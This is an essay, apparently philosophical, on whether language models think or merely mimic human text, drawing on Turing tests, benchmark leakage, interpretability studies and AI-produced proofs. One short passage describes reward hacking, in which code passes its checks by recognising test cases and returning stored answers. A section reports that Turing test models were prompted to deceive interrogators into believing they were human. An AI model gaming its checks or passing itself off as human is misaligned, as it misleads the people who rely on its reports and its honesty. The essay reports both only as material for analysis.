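In the first stage, pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the piece that actually came next. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that similarity to human text is the only target. If the world were different but people had written the same things, the model would give the same answers. The charge that the system is built to sound human fits this stage well, but even here sounding plausible is not enough. Suppose a page in the training data gives the answer to a chemistry problem as 4.7 grams. The procedure penalises the model for favouring 3.9, although a reader who didn't do the calculation would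 find 3.9 just as convincing. Training a model to closely imitate people who are right therefore also trains it, to some extent, to be right.

Next, developers usually tune the model on human preferences. People compare replies and choose the one they prefer, and further training makes replies of that kind more likely. The charge is strongest here, because the reward does depend on a reader's impression. A confident, well-organised answer may beat a correct one if the person judging can't tell which is correct. Yet developers also use tuning to make models less likely to pass for people. A contributor to Leiter Reports says that they have tuned models specifically to claim not to be conscious, so the denials aren't evidence either way. An ordinary chatbot will also normally say that it is an AI when asked whether it is human, which counts against the idea that it was built to deceive functionalists.

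A third kind of training uses verifiable rewards, which the model gets only when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for instance by running its code or comparing its final number with the right one. It gets no reward for resembling a human writer or pleasing a reader. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that models rewarded for correct answers or successful actions are no longer pure mimics. They still think the models' core abilities rest on the imitation learned in pretraining. They say the mimicry argument will no longer apply if developers can someday train models mainly through direct engagement with the world.

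They are probably right about where the models' language comes from. But if a model can solve problems after training with verifiable rewards that it could not solve before, imitation of human text does not explain the improvement. One problem with verifiable rewards is that a program can pass the checks by recognising the test cases and returning stored answers. A tester can expose this by changing the cases, but it is much harder to think of a change that would expose a fluent, thoughtless essay.

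### The San Diego Turing test

The charge applies most directly to the Turing test, in which the machine's whole aim is to seem human. Chen and colleagues put this test in their lowest tier of evidence. The experiment in which GPT-4.5 passed it was the work of Jones and Bergen (2026), who describe it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. (Benjamin Bergen is a cognitive scientist at San Diego, and not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary.)

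They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants in research. In each game, an interrogator messaged two witnesses at once on a split screen, a person and a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Participants played four games as interrogator and four as witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

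The researchers prompted every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and told it that it was about to take part in a Turing test. The prompt also included the rules, recent news and some facts that the human participants would know. For some games the researchers added a persona, telling the model to write as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also included ELIZA, the rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

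| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. With the persona, neither model did significantly worse than that in either group, so both passed by the usual standard. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people.

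These figures are hard to read as a measurement of intelligence. A paragraph about slang doubled GPT-4.5's success, but it can't have made the model much cleverer. GPT-4o, which could write essays and computer programs, did no better than ELIZA, a chatbot that picks out key words. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's ignorance of something was one of the more reliable grounds for a correct verdict, so a model has to hide knowledge to pass. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making humanlike mistakes.

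Jones and Bergen consider whether the models passed by using superficial tricks. They think tricks can't fully explain the result, because each game compares the machine with a real person, and the machine has to seem more human than half of those people. That is a fair point, though they also suggest that the people might have done as well as the model if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. They conclude that the test measures likeness to humans and should count as evidence of intelligence only alongside other kinds of evidence.

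ELIZA's results allow a rough estimate of the missing number in Bayes's rule, the chance that an unintelligent system would win a game. Two ordinary people competing as witnesses would each win half their games on average, while ELIZA, which nobody considers intelligent, won 23%. Starting again from 0.2, a single win raises the probability of intelligence only to about 0.35. Winning half of several hundred games is much better evidence that a system isn't like ELIZA. But a critic such as Salvaggio worries about a system trained on far more human writing than ELIZA's author could have put into rules, and ELIZA's score doesn't show how often such a system would win if it were unintelligent.

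The deception in this experiment came from the researchers' prompt. Jones and Bergen say that without any prompt a language model would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. OpenAI had built a system that could play a human when told to but was not good at working out how to do so on its own.

### Longer games, Finnish and speech

Jones and Bergen ran a further study in which every game lasted fifteen minutes instead of five, and the extra time did not help interrogators catch the language models. The study used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. In 396 games with 205 participants, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

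*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers had predicted that the language and culture would make imitation harder and that judges would do better than chance. The judges did no better than chance. Of their 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the San Diego result depended on English or on American small talk.

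Judges have done better in other set-ups. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier two-party version in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games with a bot. Speech seems harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were correct about 73% of the time.

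Language models can also act as the judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave them pairs of written dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a careful reader can evidently still find differences in the text. A model that passes a Turing test has therefore written well enough to convince the particular people judging it. Schwitzgebel and Pober would expect a mimic to succeed this way, as a viceroy butterfly does when it fools birds, even though an entomologist could identify it.

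### When the test is in the training data

Another version of the charge concerns exams and benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. The worry is that the model was trained on the answers. A contributor to Leiter Reports who works on computer vision explains that AI companies collect as much of the internet as they can, so benchmark questions may end up in the training data without anybody meaning to cheat. A model trained on a question and its answer may well have memorised both. Some benchmark creators keep their questions secret to prevent this, but that makes it harder for outsiders to judge what a high score means.

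The same discussion includes an example of how much a familiar test can overstate a model's ability. MultiChallenge, which introduced a benchmark for long conversations, reported that leading models had near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks of that kind. On the new one, the best of them, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, scored 41.4%. Leakage may have inflated the old scores, or developers may have tuned their models to that style of question. The new test may also have been harder, since its creators set out to find things that models did badly.

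Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, raises the same difficulty over time. Another contributor puts the early scores between 2% and 14%. Later models have scored far higher, but the exam's creators had published the questions, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise is due to greater ability. Comparing a model's scores on the published questions with its scores on new, equally hard ones would give a much better idea.

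Even problems that look unsolved can have answers in the training data. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and early in 2026 AI systems began to solve some of them. According to a paper quoted at Leiter Reports, four such solutions, first announced as new, were already in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 article had answered another problem, though its authors seemed not to have noticed. The systems may not have copied these answers, since people rediscover old results too. It is also highly plausible, according to the paper, that earlier mathematicians had solved the remaining problems without bothering to publish. But a correct solution is weaker evidence of reasoning when an answer was available to copy.

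Leakage is easier to deal with than mimicry, because new questions remove it. If a model has memorised last year's law exam, an exam written after its training will reveal this. But a new exam helps little if the examiners mark essays by how lawyerly they sound, since a model that is good at mimicry can sound lawyerly on any question.

### Which evidence the charge weakens

Salvaggio's criticism most weakens the first of Chen and colleagues' three tiers. We would expect a model trained on human text and tuned on human preferences to hold a short conversation, sound thoughtful or express doubt, whether or not it thinks. So the Turing test results add little to the case for general intelligence, beyond ruling out very simple programs. They matter historically, because for decades many people thought that no machine could pass.

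The evidence from the expert tier is mixed. Marks for an essay or a legal opinion depend partly on how it reads, and published exams may have leaked into the training data. Code that passes tests the model has never seen is stronger evidence, as is a correct answer to a new olympiad problem. Training a model to answer correctly makes it better at the task, so it doesn't spoil this evidence, just as months of practice don't spoil a student's good result on a new mathematics exam.

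A defender of Salvaggio could reply that practice might produce only a narrow skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unfamiliar to us. If so, success at checked mathematics and coding tells us less about a model's judgement elsewhere than it would about a person's. This is a good reason to test models on many kinds of task, especially ones they were not trained for, but the successes are still real. New mathematics is the clearest case, because nobody had written down the answer for a model to memorise, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how human it sounds.

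## What happens inside a language model when it answers?

Salvaggio describes a language model as shuffling words towards plausible neighbours. A functionalist will want to know whether that is all that happens. If a thought is a state with the right causes and effects, a model thinks about spiders only if some state inside it plays the role that thinking about spiders plays in us. Researchers can look for such states more directly in a model than in a brain, because with full access they can read and change any number the model computes.

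### From prompt to word

Suppose a user types "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and the model adds "basketball". Software first splits the text into tokens, mostly words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At first, each vector records little more than which token it stands for. The vectors then pass through many layers, and each layer adds to them, so they serve as a shared memory for the whole network.

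Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position, it scores the earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The rest of the layer works on each position separately and can act as a store of facts. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains how these parts produce the answer in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses to a paper from Anthropic. At "Jordan", attention brings in "Michael" from the position before. Further layers use the combined name like a database key to look up what the model learned about the man, including basketball and Chicago. This happens before the model reaches the word "sport", when nothing yet indicates which fact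 it will need. At "of", attention fetches the relevant fact.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose there are only three candidates, "basketball" with a score of 5, "baseball" with 3 and "golf" with 2. With T = 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, they are 63%, 23% and 14%, so the model gives unlikely answers more often. A program takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Six misconceptions about large language models* therefore distinguishes the probabilities a model has learned from any particular answer, which is only one sample from them.

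Salvaggio's description fits the end of this process. Each run produces a list of tokens with probabilities, a program picks one of the tokens, and neither step checks the result against the world. The description also fits some of what happens earlier. The model presumably connects Michael Jordan with basketball because people have often written about them together.

But the description is misleading about what happens in between. The user's words stay in place while the vectors change, and the vector at "Jordan" comes to carry information about basketball that no word in the prompt expresses. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that critics who dismiss models as text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism that achieves it. If the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of the world, training may produce one. That is a good reason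 to look inside a language model, but it doesn't establish that we will find a world model there.

### A rhyme, a capital and a sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed particular answers. They built a more readable approximation of the model, in which many units corresponded to recognisable concepts, and mapped which concepts influenced which. They then tested the map by suppressing or adding concepts in the original model.

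In one test, the researchers prompted the model to write a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended its second line with "rabbit". The researchers found "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the end of the first line, whereas a program that only looked for the next plausible word might be expected to search for a rhyme when it reached the end of the second. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it.

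In another test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It represented Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. When they replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, active at the same time. A correct answer can therefore come partly from two-step reasoning and partly from association, and no one can tell from the answer alone how much each contributed.

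To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in the external commentary that people also give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes. So the mismatch doesn't show that the model wasn't calculating, but it does mean that we can't find out whether or how a model thinks by asking it.

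Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published examples show what can happen inside a model but don't establish what usually happens.

### The reported workspace

Anthropic announced a more ambitious result in July 2026. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all the processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report that Claude models have something like this workspace. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. In *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Axios notes that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels anything.

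Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. Imagine nudging the vector at one layer and position very slightly and recording how the final vectors change, at that position and at every later one. A table of these effects for all possible small nudges is called a Jacobian matrix. The researchers averaged such matrices over a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ at or after t

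Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. When the researchers multiply a vector by J and convert the result into token scores, they get a ranked list of words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It also gives a direction for each word, so they can replace one concept with another without changing the rest of the vector.

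They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in clearly earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't just have some "8" mixed into it. If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

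A thought can also serve many purposes. Someone thinking of France can go on to name its capital, its language or its continent. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model as it processed prompts about all three, and it gave the right answers for China. But across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

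The most revealing experiment used passages of Spanish prose. While the model read the question, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
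| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

All of these tasks require the model to register the language, but only the first three depended on the state that the lens had found, while continuing the passage relied on something else. The researchers found a similar split when they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across many layers. The model still wrote fluently and classified the mood of a text as well as before, but its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less if it could write out its working, perhaps because it could then keep the intermediate results in the text. Much of what a model does may therefore be close to what Salvaggio describes, but some tasks require it to work out a concept and then use it.

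The lens has serious limits. The directions it finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. It can identify only concepts that have a single token. Its output is a list without structure, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may appear together with no sign of how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how information gets into the supposed workspace.

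### Does it deserve the name?

Erik Hoel, who studies consciousness, thinks the result is close to trivial. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, he argues that researchers who search for states disposed to affect a model's words will naturally find states that the model can report and reason with. He also notes that Gurnee and colleagues exclude the final layers, where the lens mostly shows the model's next word, from the workspace and admit that this boundary was "somewhat post-hoc".

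Hoel has a point about how widely the model uses these states, since the lens selects states that influence the model's words. His objection explains the Spanish experiment less well, because we might expect such a state to affect the continuation too, and it didn't. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues took an independent measurement of each intermediate concept and separated the part that the lens directions could capture from the rest. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% when they swapped the rest.

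*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow or persist through the layers, stay steady over the following tokens and are similar across contexts. A document's topic is likely to have these properties, unlike the current word's part of speech. This accounts for several of Anthropic's findings without any theory of consciousness, though the paper leaves open whether such directions also form a workspace.

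For functionalists, replication matters more than the name. Nanda and two junior researchers repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and he is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results. But the rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, which he thinks may reflect a weaker model or mistakes by his team. In two-step recall, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the sceptic's explanation may be correct for Qwen. Hoel cites an early outside analysis of other open models that found no sharp division into early, workspace and output layers. The best evidence of silent multi-step reasoning therefore comes from Claude models, and outsiders can't inspect their internals to check it.

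In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness distinguish three claims. The first is that a model has some representations it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a single connected stream, and the third is that the stream also coordinates specialised modules, as in the original theory. The researchers find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. Only the first is needed to say that a model has states that behave somewhat like thoughts.

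### Impossible streets

A system can also make excellent predictions without a coherent picture of what it is predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn, so by that measure they seemed to know the city.

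Vafa and colleagues applied a stricter test. A network should allow the same onward journeys after any two routes that end at the same corner. The networks often failed this test, and when the researchers reconstructed the map that the routes implied, it contained streets that couldn't exist. As a result, networks trained on efficient routes did much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours. Networks trained on random wandering handled detours better.

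In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. It predicted their paths accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. These networks were trained only on routes or orbits, so the results aren't direct evidence about a chatbot trained on physics textbooks, but they do undermine the argument that good prediction requires a good model of the world.

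Dehaene and Naccache cite a contrary result from chess. In a network trained only on written records of games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", Adam Karvonen found an encoding of the whole board and an estimate of a player's strength. Prediction evidently sometimes produces an accurate internal model and sometimes shortcuts that work until conditions change, so researchers have to check each case.

### Definitions without use

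GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of failure after the façades of Potemkin villages.

They begin with why exams work for people. Let f be a way of interpreting a concept, which sorts examples into right and wrong, and let f* be the correct way. Examiners look for a small set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f a person might have,

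if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Someone who can define a haiku properly will usually recognise one, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A language model might misunderstand them in ways that no person would. It could then answer every question in S correctly and still have the wrong interpretation, which an exam designed for people would not reveal.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they misclassified examples of it about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, made the fewest errors in classification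 but tied for the highest error rate in editing.

This damages a functionalist case more than an ordinary mistake would. The belief that alternate lines should rhyme is supposed to guide both what someone says about the scheme and how she writes in it. If one state produces the definition and an unconnected one produces the verse, neither plays the role of that belief. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but many people who can define iambic pentameter couldn't write a line of it. The gap is most worrying when anyone who knows the definition could easily do the task, as with the rhyme.

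The seven models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 and early 2025. Current systems can't have error rates this high in every field, since a system that proves new theorems has to apply definitions correctly over many steps. But the gap may remain in literature and psychology, where no program checks the work.

### The same ratings for different reasons

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (*PNAS*, 2025), Edoardo Loru, Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues examined whether language models and people who reach similar verdicts do so in the same way. They asked six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1, to rate the reliability of news outlets, and compared the ratings with those of experts. They also had models and ordinary participants choose criteria, gather content and justify their verdicts. Similar ratings rested on different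 criteria. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models relied more on associations between words and reliability than on reasoning about the content, and that they tended to mistake the style of a reliable source for reliability.

If that is right, the agreement could break down when a dishonest site copied the style of a good newspaper. But the study's evidence for the models' criteria is what the models wrote, and the arithmetic example shows that a model's explanation may have little to do with its computation. To confirm the difference, researchers would have to alter the suspected associations inside a model and see whether its ratings changed. The models tested were also fairly small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we can't tell from the study whether later ones judge sources differently.

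Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about Centaur in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. Centaur is a version of Llama that its developers trained on more than ten million choices by participants in psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues found that on one standard decision task, other language models given only a description of the task could match people about as closely as Centaur did. They call inferring a humanlike mechanism from humanlike results the "ascription fallacy". A functionalist of Lewis's kind would agree that this inference fails.

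### How much a functionalist can conclude

The spider experiment identifies a state with a recognisable role. A description of a web-spinning animal causes the state, and the state and a question about legs together cause the answer "8". Sekatskaya concludes that the workspace research has decisively established processes in current models that are functionally analogous to human deliberation. This conclusion is too strong, because the swaps often fail, the results for open models are mixed, and a person's thought of a spider has many more connections, such as to fear, memories and catching the spider.

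Lewis's method requires a state to fill the role a whole theory gives it, or come close. The evidence suggests that models meet this condition unevenly, because their states are well connected to some uses and poorly connected to others. A functionalist who defines thoughts by common sense can reasonably say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has something like a thought of a spider, and deny that GPT-4o understood rhyme schemes. A functionalist who relies on scientific psychology may demand more. Dehaene and Naccache call the workspace finding a landmark, but they also stress that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas a model's layers run once, in order, for each token.

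Salvaggio's own test, the production and resolution of doubt, also gives a mixed result. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes started a reply with text that went against the model's usual preferences, then let the model continue. The lens then showed "BUT", which looks like a sign of conflict. Conflict had produced an internal state, as doubt requires, but the model carried on with the reply and did not return to the option it normally preferred.

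### The Chinese room

John Searle held that no discovery of this kind could show that a computer understands anything merely by running a program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in the Chinese room, matching the shapes of Chinese characters with those in a rule book and passing out answers as good as a native speaker's, while understanding no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program can't be sufficient for understanding.

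The spider experiment would not have changed Searle's mind. If he worked through a language model's calculations by hand, he would at some point write down a list of numbers that the J-lens decodes as "spider". If someone replaced it with the list for "ant", he would hand back a 6 instead of an 8 without learning that the question was about an animal.

The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room. Understanding would belong to the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, just as a person may understand Chinese although none of her neurons does. Searle responded that he could memorise the book and do the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would hold two sets of mental states, and that we could infer nothing about the other set from the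 English speaker's ignorance.

Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, to connect its symbols with the things they stand for. Searle answered that the cameras would only bring him more symbols. Others suggested a program that copied every nerve impulse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle pictured a man opening and closing valves in water pipes arranged like the neurons, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, a simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding. He allowed that some machine other than a brain might have that power, but not just because of its program.

 

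The systems reply seems the strongest of these answers, because something can be false of a part and true of the whole. This defeats Searle's argument as a proof, but it doesn't establish that any particular system understands. Defenders of the systems reply can also point to something more specific than the whole room, because interpretability research has found internal states that respond to a description of a spider and then serve several purposes. Functionalists and followers of Searle will still disagree about whether such states could ever be enough for understanding.

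Someone who agrees with Searle can't use the impossible streets or the failed rhymes as evidence either. On Searle's view, a program that mapped New York and rhymed perfectly would understand no more than one that makes these mistakes, so the mistakes are evidence against understanding only for people who think a better program could understand.

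## Can language models produce knowledge that was not in the prompt?

In his February essay, Salvaggio says language models produce new knowledge only indirectly. He thinks the prompt and readers' interpretation of the output limit what a model can contribute.

In a weak sense, this is true of everybody. A mathematician who answers a question is responding to it too, and her answer helps nobody until someone reads it. The claim is interesting only if the prompt and the reader supply most of the content, and if they do, two predictions follow. A prompt that merely states an unsolved problem shouldn't lead to a solution, because it contains nothing a model could rearrange into one. Any apparent discovery should also depend on a sympathetic reader, so it should disappear when a program that adds no ideas of its own checks the text instead. Both predictions are testable in mathematics, because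 many open problems fit into a sentence or two and a program can check a proof.

### The Erdős problems in early 2026

The evidence gave Salvaggio some support when he wrote his essay. AI systems had begun to solve Erdős problems, but mostly easy ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers used AI to screen 700 conjectures that a website listed as open. Human experts then evaluated the results, and the researchers counted 13 conjectures as addressed. Eight of these already had published solutions, and the solutions to the other five seemed new.

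Liu (2026) says in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős results of that time as easy to obtain. One of the problems had appeared on a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Another was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. When someone at Leiter Reports asked whether the models were finding new tricks or applying known techniques, another contributor answered that it was something in between, but closer to applying known techniques.

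Strictly speaking, the first prediction had already failed, because a proof from a forgotten article isn't in the prompt either. But Salvaggio also says that a model's power is already present in language, and these results fit that view well, because mathematicians had written down either the solution or the method.

### A reader that supplies nothing

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs that a computer checks. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone could write the numbers as 2k and 2m and their sum as 2(k + m), and a small program called the kernel would check that each step follows from the definitions and rules. If the proof skips a step that Lean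 can't fill in, the check fails, even if the step seems obvious or the writing is fluent.

People still have to check that the formal statement says what they meant, since a proof with the wrong definition of "even" could be valid but useless. Checking the statement is usually much easier than checking the proof. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition.

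### The permanent of a matrix

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a matrix, a square table of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger matrix, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two share a column, and multiplies them. The permanent adds up the products of all such choices:

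PERM(A) = Σ a(1, σ(1)) × a(2, σ(2)) × … × a(n, σ(n)), over every matching σ of rows with columns

The determinant is the same sum as the permanent, but with a minus sign in front of half of the products. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives the example of a matrix with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. Its determinant is 0 and its permanent is 450.

The minus signs make the determinant much easier to calculate. A 20-by-20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products. But subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so one can turn many entries into zeros and finish in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and Valiant conjectured that none exists using only addition and multiplication.

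Anthropic's paper proves that for large n the number of additions and multiplications must be at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0

A method is efficient if it takes at most nᵏ steps for some fixed k. Since nᵏ = 2^(k log n), and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for any k, no efficient method exists. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is enough to prove the same conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and also finds the two proofs similar.

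*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while the company's researchers helped with the presentation. Lance Fortnow describes the method in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The proof splits the problem into two cases using a variant of Volker Strassen's idea. It settles one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other by diagonalisation, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. The proof uses almost no algebraic geometry, which other mathematicians had planned to use on the problem.

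People therefore supplied the question and many of the tools. But both predictions fail, because the prompt can't have contained a proof that nobody had, and Lean verified the proof without interpreting it.

### An answer nobody was looking for

Another result from November is OpenAI's proof that no method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices can have an exponent below 2.25. The exponent describes how fast the number of operations grows with n. The usual method takes about n³ multiplications, so its exponent is 3, and researchers had spent decades looking for methods with a smaller one. Google DeepMind reached 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. For n = 10,000, an exponent of 2.25 means about a billion operations instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors, which can be enormous.

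In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Bill Gasarch recalls that after October he expected either that someone would improve on 2.25, or that nobody would for a while and he would begin to suspect that it was optimal. It never occurred to him that anyone would prove that it was. Because he hadn't thought of looking for a proof, he can hardly have read one into OpenAI's output.

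### How often this happens

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems, which may tell us more about what models can usually do than a few successes on famous problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it failed on more than 90% of them, a caveat that Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

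Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so the other prompts may have contained hints. But a model given a hint would still have to produce the proof, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI's staff could have given useful hints for hundreds of problems that specialists in many fields had failed to solve.

Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. This matters because a fast search can sometimes find a counterexample without much insight, whereas a general proof has to cover every case, often infinitely many. OpenAI's release was also part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) wrote in December that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months.

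### Borrowed tricks

Salvaggio could give up the claim about the prompt and say instead that the models' discoveries come from the human writing in their training data. The mathematician Roman Sauer offers some support for this in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it, along with two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thinks could not be further apart. Liu also mentions researchers who suspected that key ideas in some of OpenAI's August results came from their own unpublished work.

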